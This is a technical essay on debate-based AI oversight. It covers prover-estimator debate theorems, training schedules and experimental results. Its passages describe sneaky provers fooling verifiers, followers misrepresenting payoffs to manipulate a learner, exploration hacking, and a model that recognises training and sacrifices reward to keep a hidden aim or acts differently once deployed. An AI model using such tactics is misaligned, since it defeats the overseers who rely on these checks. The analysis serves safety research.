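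Weaker correlations also limit the benefit of voting. If the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.01, averaging any number of pieces reduces the variance no more than averaging 100 independent ones would. If each piece has an error rate of 1%, the vote could still fail about once in 2,400 cases. The post's author, an independent student, had not had a specialist check the argument, but these calculations follow from standard results in probability.

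The post no longer applies as an objection to the completeness theorem, because the 2026 definition of stability already lets the estimator correlate its errors in any way. The value of 1.8 for the nine drug studies allows for the case where the estimator declares all nine unsound together, and the honest prover still gets its reward.

The post still applies to what people can learn about the world from a successful debate. The theorem takes the oracle's answers and the rule for combining them as given. If all nine studies used the same faulty blood-pressure monitor and the human judge doesn't know this, the judge will approve whichever study the prover picks. Both debaters will expect that approval, and the protocol will reward the claim that the drug works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that consulting the oracle cannot establish independence, that anyone who relies on voting for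 stability must therefore establish it in some other way, and that safety then depends on it.

The post suggests measuring the correlation in past debates with the same prover and ignoring votes whose worst-case failure rate is too high. This requires a long record of cases in which the correct answer eventually became known. A patient prover could also keep its evidence independent until the judge trusted it.

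## Why near-equilibrium play gives correct answers

Prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest prover a minimum payoff and limits what a prover with a given error rate can earn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two bounds in their Theorem 6.2 to show that a prover close to a Stackelberg equilibrium answers nearly all questions correctly.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

Let *h* stand for 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the payoff an honest prover gets from an honest estimator after *d* rounds of decomposition, and let ε be a small number that the designer chooses. The July 2026 version of the theorem needs the following:

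- The questions come from a fixed distribution and have yes-or-no answers. Whichever answer is right has a checkable proof, which breaks down over *d* rounds into *q* subclaims per round.
- The prover may choose from any set of strategies. The estimator may choose from all circuits up to a size proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η², where *n* is the length of the question and η = ε*h*. Each gate of the circuit may run a prover strategy.
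- One of the prover's strategies correctly answers the main question and every subclaim, except on a fraction ε*h* of questions at most.
- The decomposition is ρ-stable, again except on a fraction ε*h* of questions at most.
- The two strategies form an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, and α is less than ε*h*.

The prover then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

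Suppose that a prover defends a code change over three rounds, and that each claim holds only if both of its two subclaims hold. This gives ρ = 2 and eight pieces of evidence at the bottom. With ε = 0.02, the quantities are:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payoff *h* | 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ | 0.0625 |
| Slack in the soundness bound, η | ε*h* | 0.00125 |
| Upper limit on the tolerance α | ε*h* | 0.00125 |
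| Share of questions on which each condition may fail | ε*h* | 0.125% |
| Guaranteed accuracy | 1 − 5ε | 90% |

The two bounds put the leader's value *V* between 0.060 and about 0.064. The lower bound holds because an honest prover gets at least 0.060 on average whatever the estimator does. The upper bound holds because, even if a prover is always right, some permitted estimator limits its payoff to 0.0625 + 0.00125.

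### The proof

Let *A* be the prover's strategy in the equilibrium, and let γ be the fraction of questions that *A* gets wrong. Let *r*(*A*) be the estimator's reply to *A*, and let *P*(*A*, *B*) be the prover's average payoff when it plays *A* against an estimator *B*. The game is zero-sum, so the estimator's average payoff is −*P*(*A*, *B*).

1. By soundness, some permitted estimator *B*′ holds this prover to *P*(*A*, *B*′) ≤ (1 − γ)*h* + η.
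2. The equilibrium estimator is within α of its best response, so it does at most α worse than *B*′. Therefore *P*(*A*, *r*(*A*)) ≤ (1 − γ)*h* + η + α.
3. By completeness, there is an honest strategy *H* with *P*(*H*, *B*) ≥ (1 − 2ε)*h* for every estimator *B*. That includes *r*(*H*), whatever it is.
4. The equilibrium prover is within α of the best payoff it could get by committing to something else, and it could have committed to *H*. Therefore *P*(*A*, *r*(*A*)) ≥ (1 − 2ε)*h* − α.
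5. Steps 2 and 4 bound the same payoff from above and below, so (1 − 2ε)*h* − α ≤ (1 − γ)*h* + η + α. Rearranging gives γ ≤ 2ε + η/*h* + 2α/*h*.
6. Since η/*h* = ε and α/*h* is less than ε, γ is less than 5ε.

In the example, the prover's payoff is at most 0.065 − 0.0625γ by step 2 and at least 0.05875 by step 4. A prover that is wrong on 20% of questions can earn at most 0.0525. It would gain at least 0.0075 by switching to honesty, which is six times the permitted tolerance, so it can't be part of the equilibrium. The two bounds are equal at γ = 0.1, so a prover in equilibrium is wrong on at most 10% of questions.

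The 10% limit on errors combines 4 percentage points from the questions on which the conditions fail, 2 from the slack η, and 2 from each player's tolerance. Even if both players played perfectly, errors would therefore still be possible on up to 6% of questions.

### Which replies the proof uses

The definition of equilibrium requires the estimator to reply well to every strategy the prover might have chosen, but step 2 of the proof only requires a good reply to *A*, the strategy the prover actually plays. Step 4 requires nothing of the estimator, because the honest strategy earns its minimum against any reply. A developer therefore doesn't need an estimator that replies well to every possible prover. In the inspection game, by contrast, the inspector's choice depended on how the firm would have responded to other inspection rates.

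For the same reason, the proof also works for an approximate Nash equilibrium in the same strategies. If the estimator's strategy *B* stays fixed while the prover considers switching to *H*, the prover still expects at least (1 − 2ε)*h*, and the remaining steps are unchanged. The Stackelberg version is preferable because such an equilibrium always exists here. In the paper, each player has finitely many deterministic strategies, so one can find the best estimator for each prover and then pick the prover with the highest resulting payoff. A Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies may not exist, as in Matching Pennies.

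### The tolerance shrinks with every round

The limit on α is ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, so each additional round divides it by ρ. In the table, ε is always 0.02. The last column gives the number of debates a developer would need to measure an average payoff with a standard error of α, if the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 1.

| Rounds | Limit on α, ρ = 1.5 | Limit on α, ρ = 2 | Debates needed, ρ = 2 |
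|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | 640,000 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.00016 | 41 million |
| 10 | 0.00023 | 0.0000098 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.0000040 | 0.0000000095 | 11 million billion |

If payoffs vary less from debate to debate, the developer needs fewer debates, but the number still grows by a factor of ρ² with each added round unless the variation also shrinks as rounds are added. At 20 rounds with ρ = 2, nobody could tell by measuring payoffs whether a trained pair satisfies the theorem's condition.

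Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocol, prover-estimator debate, with a simpler recursive debate in which the opponent picks subclaims at random. With nine subclaims per round and six rounds, this opponent reaches a single flawed piece of evidence about once in 531,441 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the difference in payoff between honesty and frequent lying is of order 1/ρᵈ, so they estimate that a useful training signal appears after about ρᵈ debates. For ρ = 1.8 and d = 6, that is about 34 debates. This estimate applies when the signal is a rare but obvious loss. If the payoff also fluctuates for other reasons, the number is closer to 34², or about 1,200, which is still far below 531,441.

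The required size of the estimator also grows, because η shrinks along with *h*. In the three-round example, where the argument has only eight pieces of evidence, the formula gives a size of about 737 million times the length of the question, before applying a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

More generally, an extra round multiplies the bound by a little over ρ² and the amount of evidence by *q*. The bound can grow more slowly than the argument only if ρ is below the square root of *q*. A rule that accepts a claim if at least five of nine subclaims hold meets this condition, with ρ = 1.8 and a square root of 3. A rule that requires eight of nine fails it, with ρ = 4.5, and so does the rule in the example, which requires both of two. The condition is stricter than stability alone. A designer who wants the estimator to be small relative to the argument has to meet it or hope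 that an estimator much smaller than the one in the proof is enough.

That hope is reasonable up to a point, because the formula gives a sufficient size, and a much smaller one may be enough. Comparing the estimator's size with the amount of evidence also leaves out the human time needed. Checking the whole argument directly would take a human judgement for every piece of evidence, while each debate takes only one.

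The proof also depends on the stated size. If a developer trains only smaller estimators, the estimator in step 1 may not be available to the follower, and step 2 would then fail.

### Questions on which the assumptions fail

In the example, the provability and stability conditions may each fail on 0.125% of questions, or 0.25% together. These questions account for 4 of the 10 percentage points of possible error because an honest prover can lose far more in one bad debate than it gains in a good one. If the prover misjudges the subclaims, it may lose a payment with weight 1 at the oracle's check, 16 times the honest payoff.

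The published proof gets its minimum of (1 − 2ε)*h* by allowing for a fall of at most 1 in the prover's payoff on each of these questions. A fall of 1 on each reduces the average payoff by 0.0025, from 0.0625 to 0.060. But the protocol's rules permit a larger fall. The weights in the example are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 for the consistency checks and 1 for the oracle's check, which add up to 1.875. A prover that got everything wrong could therefore end with −1.875, a fall of 1.9375 from its usual payoff. These rewards exceed the range from −1 to 1 set by the paper's general definition of a debate, but even within that range the fall could be 1.0625.

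With a fall of 1.9375 on each failing question, the honest prover's guaranteed average is 0.0577 instead of 0.060, and the guaranteed accuracy is about 86% instead of 90%. In general, the 5 in 5ε becomes

3 + 2(1 + 1/ρ + 1/ρ² + … + 1/ρᵈ⁺¹)

which stays below 7 if ρ is at least 2. If ρ is close to 1, the sum grows with the number of rounds, and so does the constant.

This problem is minor and easy to fix. In the example, the theorem gives 5ε again if each condition fails on at most about 0.064% of questions, roughly half the published allowance. Actual losses would probably also be smaller, since the prover would lose the full amount only if it misjudged every round. A prover that recognised such a question could avoid the loss by saying in each round that the estimator's probability is about right, which brings neither gain nor loss.

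### Inferring accuracy from the payoff

Step 2 of the proof also works in reverse. If a developer observes an average payoff *v* for the prover, and the estimator is within α of its best response, then the prover's accuracy is at least

(*v* − η − α)/*h*

In the example, a payoff of 0.060 implies an accuracy of at least 16 × (0.060 − 0.0025), or 92%. The inference relies only on soundness, so it holds even if the decomposition is unstable, the prover cannot answer its own subclaims, or its strategy is far from optimal. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a developer can tell from the prover's payoff whether training has succeeded. A low payoff is less informative, because a prover may give correct answers but have only unstable arguments for them.

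The inference does depend on the estimator. If it is further from its best response, the developer has to subtract the larger distance in place of α:

| Prover's average payoff | Estimator within 0.00125 of its best response | Within 0.01 | Within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | at least 92% accurate | at least 78% | at least 14% |
| 0.050 | at least 76% | at least 62% | no guarantee |
| 0.030 | at least 44% | at least 30% | no guarantee |

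Suppose the estimator has learned nothing and gives every claim a probability of 0.5. A prover that answers every question wrongly still collects half of the initial payment, or about 0.031. It can then say "about right" at the consistency checks, steer the debate to a subclaim that it knows to be true, and say "too low" at the oracle's check, which gains it 0.5. Its total is 0.53, more than eight times what an honest prover gets from an honest estimator.

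A developer who knew the theory would find a payoff of 0.53 suspicious, since no prover can average more than about 0.065 against an estimator that is near its best response. But if the prover collected the 0.5 in only one debate out of 17, it would average 0.061, which is unremarkable for an honest prover. The developer therefore can't tell from the payoff alone whether the prover is honest and the estimator good, or the prover dishonest and the estimator bad.

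Guan and Hou (2026) observed this kind of estimator in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained small language models on a version of the protocol. In a sample debate after training, the estimator's probabilities were near 0.5 at every level, and the rewards correlated only weakly with correctness.

The developer therefore needs separate evidence about the estimator. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) suggests freezing the prover and training the estimator further. The paper proposes this test to detect exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them, but the test also gives evidence about how far the estimator is from its best response. With more training against the prover that is always wrong, the estimator should learn to bet against its answers, and the prover's payoff would fall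 sharply. If the payoff instead stays at 0.061, the developer has some evidence that the estimator was already close to its best response. This evidence is limited because the extra training may also have failed to find a better response.

### What the theorem does not claim

UK AISI divides the argument for deploying a system trained by debate into four claims: training has reached an approximate equilibrium, a system in such an equilibrium makes few mistakes, the error rate stays low during deployment, and the remaining mistakes cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. Theorem 6.2 supports only the second claim, and it does so for an average over questions.

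A prover that is 90% accurate on average can still be wrong every time about a particular subject. Suppose 8% of the training questions concern cryptographic code, and the prover gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 92%, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. UK AISI proposes putting especially important outputs through several debates and using them only if they pass every time. This reduces errors from the protocol's random draws, but it may not help with the cryptography questions, because the prover in the theorem is a fixed function of the question and gives the same wrong answer each time.

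Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that any analysis of this kind has to settle for averages, but they leave open how to make that belief precise.

The average is also specific to the distribution of training questions. If cryptographic code makes up 40% of the questions after deployment instead of 8%, the same prover's accuracy drops from 92% to 60%, although its strategy hasn't changed. A system that can tell deployment from training could do even worse, because the theorem places no limit on how it answers questions that never occur in training. UK AISI proposes to keep holding debates about the system's answers during deployment and to keep retraining it on the results. The system will still make some mistakes before each round of retraining, so this is acceptable only if a few mistakes can do little harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concedes that its argument about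 the error rate breaks down in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used in them.

The theorem defines correctness by a proof whose individual steps are accepted by an oracle, which stands for human judgement. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what would happen if people systematically rated cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up a much larger computation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If human bias makes the result of that computation unsafe, a debate that reproduces it faithfully is unsafe too. He gave automated safety research as a worrying case, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

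The theorem also gives no guarantee if the prover has no stable decomposition into subclaims that it can answer. Step 3 of the proof then fails, because an estimator may be able to push an honest prover's payoff to zero or below. The prover may have no incentive to give a correct answer rather than a guess, even if both systems can identify the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Soundness still limits the payoff from wrong answers, so a developer would see a low payoff and know not to rely on the prover. This protection requires the estimator to play near its best response and the developer to act on the low payoff.

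Mathematical proofs are the obvious case, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody has yet worked out how many questions of interest divide cleanly into these two kinds of claim, so it is unclear whether this approach would cover most of them.

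## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The accuracy guarantee for prover-estimator debate covers only pairs of systems already close to equilibrium. Developers train language models through many small updates, and the theorem does not show that these updates bring the systems close to equilibrium. Whether they do depends on how the developer schedules the two players' updates and on whether each player can learn from its rewards.

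### Commitment as a training schedule

To reproduce the order of commitment exactly, a developer would freeze the leader, train the follower until it stopped improving, change the leader slightly and train the follower again. Each update to the leader would then require a complete training run for the follower. A schedule that needs less compute keeps the same follower throughout and updates it several times for each update to the leader, or in larger steps. The leader then learns against something close to a best response.

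Suppose each follower update removes a tenth of the follower's distance from its best response, and each leader update moves that best response by one unit. With one follower update per leader update, the follower ends up 9 units from its best response. With five, it ends up about 1.4 units away, and with 20, about 0.14.

If both players take gradient steps simultaneously with the same step size, each moves in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other's strategy stayed fixed. In Matching Pennies, this drives them away from the equilibrium. Each strategy can be written as its probability of heads minus its probability of tails, so that 0 is an even mix. If the leader starts at 0.5 and the follower at 0, with a step size of 0.1, the pair spirals outward, and its distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.5 to 0.82 after 100 steps. The pair still spirals outward if the follower's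 step size is five times as large.

If the follower instead moves all the way to its best response before each leader update, the leader reaches an even mix after five updates and stays within 0.1 of it, but the follower's best response keeps switching between always heads and always tails.

### What the convergence results cover

Even with a fast follower, training doesn't reach the Stackelberg equilibrium in every game. In von Stackelberg's market, a leader that learns slowly stops at an output of 4 because it ignores how the follower will respond. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a remedy, from a 2020 paper by Fiez and colleagues, that adds a correction to the leader's update. The correction is the effect of the follower's strategy on the leader's payoff, multiplied by the rate at which the follower's response changes with the leader's strategy.

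In the market, each unit the follower produces reduces the leader's earnings by *a*, and the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the leader adds. The correction is therefore *a*/2, which changes the slope of the leader's earnings from 6 − 1.5*a* to 6 − *a*, so the leader stops at its Stackelberg output of 6.

Fiez and colleagues prove that if the leader's steps also become negligible compared with the follower's, the procedure converges locally, with high probability, to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium. For large models, the correction takes too much computation because it involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter of the follower. An approximation takes less computation but may fail to converge.

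Debate does not need the correction because it is zero-sum. If payoffs change smoothly, a small change in the follower's best response has almost no effect on the follower's payoff, and therefore almost none on the leader's. This argument does not apply to a prover-verifier game in which the players share some interests.

A more serious limitation is that the equilibrium is only local. A leader in a local equilibrium can't gain by changing its strategy slightly, but the proof for debate compares the prover's payoff with that of an honest strategy, which may be very different from its current one. A prover that writes vague arguments might get a lower payoff if it made them slightly more specific, but a much higher one if it argued properly. It could then stay in a local equilibrium to which the theorem doesn't apply.

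Other guarantees cover only the average of the strategies the players use during training. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) train a leader and a faster follower in a game that is zero-sum apart from penalties for moving away from the original model. They give a guarantee of this kind and list convergence of the final policies as an open problem. To deploy the average, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and draw one at random for each use. The guarantee also requires the payoff function to have a simple shape, which it does when the players adjust probabilities directly but generally does not when they adjust the weights of a neural network.

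A leader could avoid local traps by learning the follower's response to every possible commitment, but this takes too many trials. The algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues finds the best commitment with probability at least 1 − ζ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of trials grows no faster than

*n*² × [ *m*⁷ × *B* × log(1/ζ) + C(*m* + *n*, *m*) ]

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of leader and follower actions and *B* is the number of bits in the payoffs. The last term limits the number of corners the algorithm may have to check. It is 184,756 if each player has 10 actions and about 138 billion if each has 20. Gradient training avoids this cost by using only the follower's responses near the leader's current strategy, which is also why its guarantees are local.

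### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In June 2026, Guan and Hou published what they describe as the first complete experiment in training language models on prover-estimator debate. They took questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words, and started each debate from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both began as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, but had separate weights. Larger language models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which decided by majority vote over several checks.

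The schedule made the prover the leader. In each iteration, the models held three debates on every question in a batch, and the estimator then learned from the transcripts. The prover learned only in every fifth iteration. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, so the prover learned in at most 20 of them.

The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the oracle's answers. The prover learned by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and was penalised for moving away from the original model.

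Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, though within a somewhat narrower range than when Guan and Hou left both models untrained. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. If 60% of the subclaims were true, calling every subclaim true would be just as accurate. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its output probabilities barely moved from those of the original model. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have produced similar results.

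In runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, the estimator's score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run used 200 gigabytes of GPU memory and took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The paper describes two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and a more conventional debate, but gives no results for either. It therefore doesn't show whether this kind of debate made answers better or worse than the alternatives.

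### What the failure is evidence of

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based learning, and argue that small models don't fully explain it. They add that the results don't refute the theory. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the agents converge to strategies that exploit the estimator or to uninformative equilibria. The measurements don't support this, because the prover barely changed during training and so had hardly begun to learn, let alone converged.

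The experiment also differed from the game in the theorem in several ways.

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's objective | the negative of the prover's payoff | Brier score on subclaims |
| Oracle | always right | language models that make mistakes |
| Prover's abilities | can answer its own subclaims | struggles to write relevant subclaims |
| Debate | as many rounds as the argument needs | few rounds and small decompositions |

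Training the estimator for accurate probabilities is reasonable, because the prover cannot exploit them. But of two imperfect estimators, the one with the better Brier score can do worse in the game. Suppose ten subclaims are all true. One estimator gives each a probability of 0.9, for a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.01. Another gives nine of them 1 and the tenth 0.7, for a better score of 0.009. The prover can pick the tenth subclaim and gain 0.3 at the oracle's check against the second estimator, compared with 0.1 against the first. The follower in this experiment was therefore not learning a best response to the prover.

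Mistakes by the oracle weaken both players' training signals. If the oracle is wrong 20% of the time, the average difference between its answers on true and false subclaims shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and detecting that difference takes about 2.8 times as many debates. Irrelevant subclaims weaken the signals further, because even judging one perfectly reveals little about the main claim.

The result is therefore good evidence that small models don't learn this protocol easily from a noisy oracle and a few rounds of updates, but weak evidence about what capable models would do with reliable rewards. Guan and Hou propose removing the obstacles one at a time, by first checking that the oracle is consistent, then training the estimator alone, and then freezing it while the prover learns. Freezing the estimator would reverse the theorem's order of commitment and let the prover search for that estimator's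 particular errors. A high reward for the prover would therefore not count against the protocol, though the test can still show whether the prover is able to learn.

### Training with the verifier as leader

Training worked better in an earlier verifier-led experiment, which used an easier task. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

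In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover against it for thousands of steps, in both its helpful and its sneaky role. For the next round, they reset both models to their original weights and changed only the verifier's training data.

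The prover was therefore a Stackelberg follower, but the verifier was not quite a leader, because it learned from the mistakes of earlier verifiers and didn't anticipate how the next prover would respond to it.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Paid reviewers, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions. When the prover was trained with the game instead, the reviewers' speed and accuracy improved from round to round and ended about the same as for the original model's solutions, although the prover solved more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put the accuracy of the game-trained prover at 60% and that of the other at 80%.

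Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps from the second round onwards. Those with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Reviewers found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws.

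One of the rewards Kirchner and colleagues tried in training fits their equilibrium theorem closely, because it always ranks a solution that suits the prover's role above one that doesn't. But with this reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The more successful reward breaks the theorem's conditions, because it gives the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, even a correct one from the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the first reward lets the helpful and sneaky provers develop different styles, so the verifier learns to recognise the style instead of the error. They may not have tuned the first reward well, but this is still more direct evidence than Guan and Hou's that the right equilibrium incentives can be hard to learn from, because here the models did learn.

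### Keeping accuracy while adding checkability

Kim and Lee used 1,024 problems to test whether their separate solver and translator avoid the accuracy loss. The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the game | 22.3% |

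The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed only about two answers in the test. Accuracy could therefore hardly have fallen, whatever the quality of the translations. Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, and the evidence for that is thin. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people.

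The single prover may also have scored low because, unlike the solver and translator together, it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of the accuracy loss.

### Comparing protocols on code

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on two tasks. One task was to decide whether two small networks have the same structure. Verifiers that could question a single prover over several rounds learned to do this almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Questioning suits this task because the verifier can ask the prover to match nodes between the networks.

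The second task used Python programs that solve coding problems. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into some of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds of training, both models learned from their own transcripts in which the verifier had judged correctly. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and the two protocols with several rounds of questioning improved accuracy the most, by around 11%.

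Part of this advantage may have come from the training method. The verifier on its own accepted few programs at first, and learning only from its correct judgements made it accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its judgements with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose sharply, but the protocols' average accuracy changed little.

They also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, since their theorem concerns worst-case errors. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure. But a verifier that misjudges a program 80% of the time will fail all ten attempts only about 11% of the time, so the count misses many serious weaknesses. The experiments show that interaction can help a weak verifier, but they didn't use the corrected leader updates, so they don't test whether those updates lead to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

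### Leader and follower in preference training

Pásztor and colleagues come closer to testing the schedule, although their game has no verifier and no correct answers. The leader writes a response to a prompt, and the follower sees both before writing its own response. A model of human preferences compares the two responses, and each player does better when its own is preferred. Because the follower sees the leader's actual response, the leader gains nothing by randomising.

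The experiments started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is half the size of Guan and Hou's smallest model, and trained it for 1,000 steps. A follower step size 5 times the leader's worked better than one equal to it or 10 times as large. The table gives the average preference for each player's responses over those of other models.

| Compared with | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 80% |
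| Model trained on a reward score | 61% | 66% |
| Model trained towards a Nash equilibrium | 50% | 59% |
| The leader itself | – | 61% |

The preference model used to calculate these numbers also provided the training signal. In a larger run, Pásztor and colleagues evaluated an 8-billion-parameter model on separate benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. Accuracy at following checkable instructions rose from 67% to 72% for the leader but fell to 62% for the follower.

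A model's small size alone therefore doesn't prevent leader-follower training from changing its behaviour. This game is much easier to learn than prover-estimator debate, since the players get a direct comparison of their responses after one exchange. The two players also shared one set of weights and differed only in their prompts, so an update meant for one could change the other. The experiment didn't measure how close either player came to its best response.

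### Followers that misrepresent their payoffs

A follower can manipulate a leader that learns from its behaviour, as the firm did to the inspector by pretending to want violations. In the erasure game that Anil and colleagues studied, a prover could manipulate a verifier by always sending a blank during training, whatever the verifier's rule is. A verifier that adapts to these messages will learn to report 1/2, which gives the prover a loss of 1.

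If the prover had instead certified every input of 1, the verifier could have settled on 0.99 after a certificate and 0.01 after a blank, and the prover's average loss would have been about 3.3. The prover does better by staying silent, which leaves the verifier guessing, just as it does when the prover leads. Chen and colleagues report that even an approximately optimal defence against such manipulation is NP-hard to compute in general.

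The usual reply is that training rewards a follower for its current behaviour. Against the rule of 0.99 and 0.01, the prover's loss is 6.6 if it stays silent and 3.3 if it certifies, so each update should push it towards certifying. To keep pretending, it would have to accept worse rewards now to get a more favourable verifier later. Kirchner and colleagues' procedure also can't reinforce such a plan across rounds, because the prover returns to its original weights each round. More generally, Chen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Haghtalab and colleagues, in which a leader more patient than its follower can induce truthful responses.

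In a zero-sum game, a follower gains nothing by misreporting its payoffs. A leader that optimises against the follower's reports gets at least its maximin value whatever the follower reports, and exactly that value when the follower is honest. An estimator in debate therefore can't improve its payoff by misreporting.

These replies assume that the follower wants the reward. A model that acquired a different aim before debate training and recognises that it is in training might accept a low reward to preserve that aim. Neither short-term rewards nor a zero-sum payoff rules this out.

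### Followers that miss their best response

An honest follower may fail to find a good reply. In prover-estimator debate, this lets a dishonest prover earn as much as an honest one. Reinforcement learning can reward a reply only if the model tries it. If a winning reply turns up in one debate out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 1,000 debates and about 95% in 30,000.

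The oracle partly solves this problem for the estimator. Each label gives the estimator a target for the probability it assigns to a subclaim, so it doesn't have to discover the right number by chance. This is an advantage of Guan and Hou's calibration training, but it works only if reliable labels are available and the estimator can learn to predict them. The prover gets less help, because it has no stable decomposition to imitate unless the developer collects examples first.

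A developer can also give the follower more computing power or more training. The amount matters, as Kirchner and colleagues show with their attackers, because a verifier that looks sound after a short attack may fail after a longer one. Extra training won't help if the follower deliberately avoids the better reply.

### Evidence of convergence for a safety case

The debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues wrote for UK AISI in 2025 therefore relies on exploration guarantees, which are reasons to believe that training has tried the strategies that could have done better. A reward curve that has levelled off is not enough, because reward can also be level when a model has hardly learned, as it roughly was for Guan and Hou's prover.

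Brown-Cohen and colleagues define approximate equilibrium by two conditions, one for each player, so a developer needs evidence about both. To test the estimator, the developer can train it further against a frozen prover. If the prover's payoff falls by more than the tolerance α, the estimator wasn't close enough to its best response. If the payoff doesn't fall, the result is less conclusive, so the developer should repeat the test with larger estimators, new starting points and different training methods.

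At equilibrium, the prover earns at least the honest payoff, so a trained prover that earns clearly less isn't near equilibrium if it can produce stable arguments. Under the July 2026 rules, a prover can also avoid any loss by never disputing a probability, so a negative average reward would show that it had not found even this simple strategy. Guan and Hou measured a negative average reward, although their rewards differed from the protocol's.

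Kirchner and colleagues' separate attackers come closest to such a test in these experiments, because they search for better replies to a frozen leader. They searched for at most 8,000 steps and started from the same kind of model as the original prover. A developer could measure how reliably such a search finds weaknesses by planting a known one. For example, the developer could train an estimator to ignore one type of false subclaim and then check whether further training in the game removes the flaw. If it doesn't, a search of the same length that finds no better reply in the real system is weak evidence of convergence.
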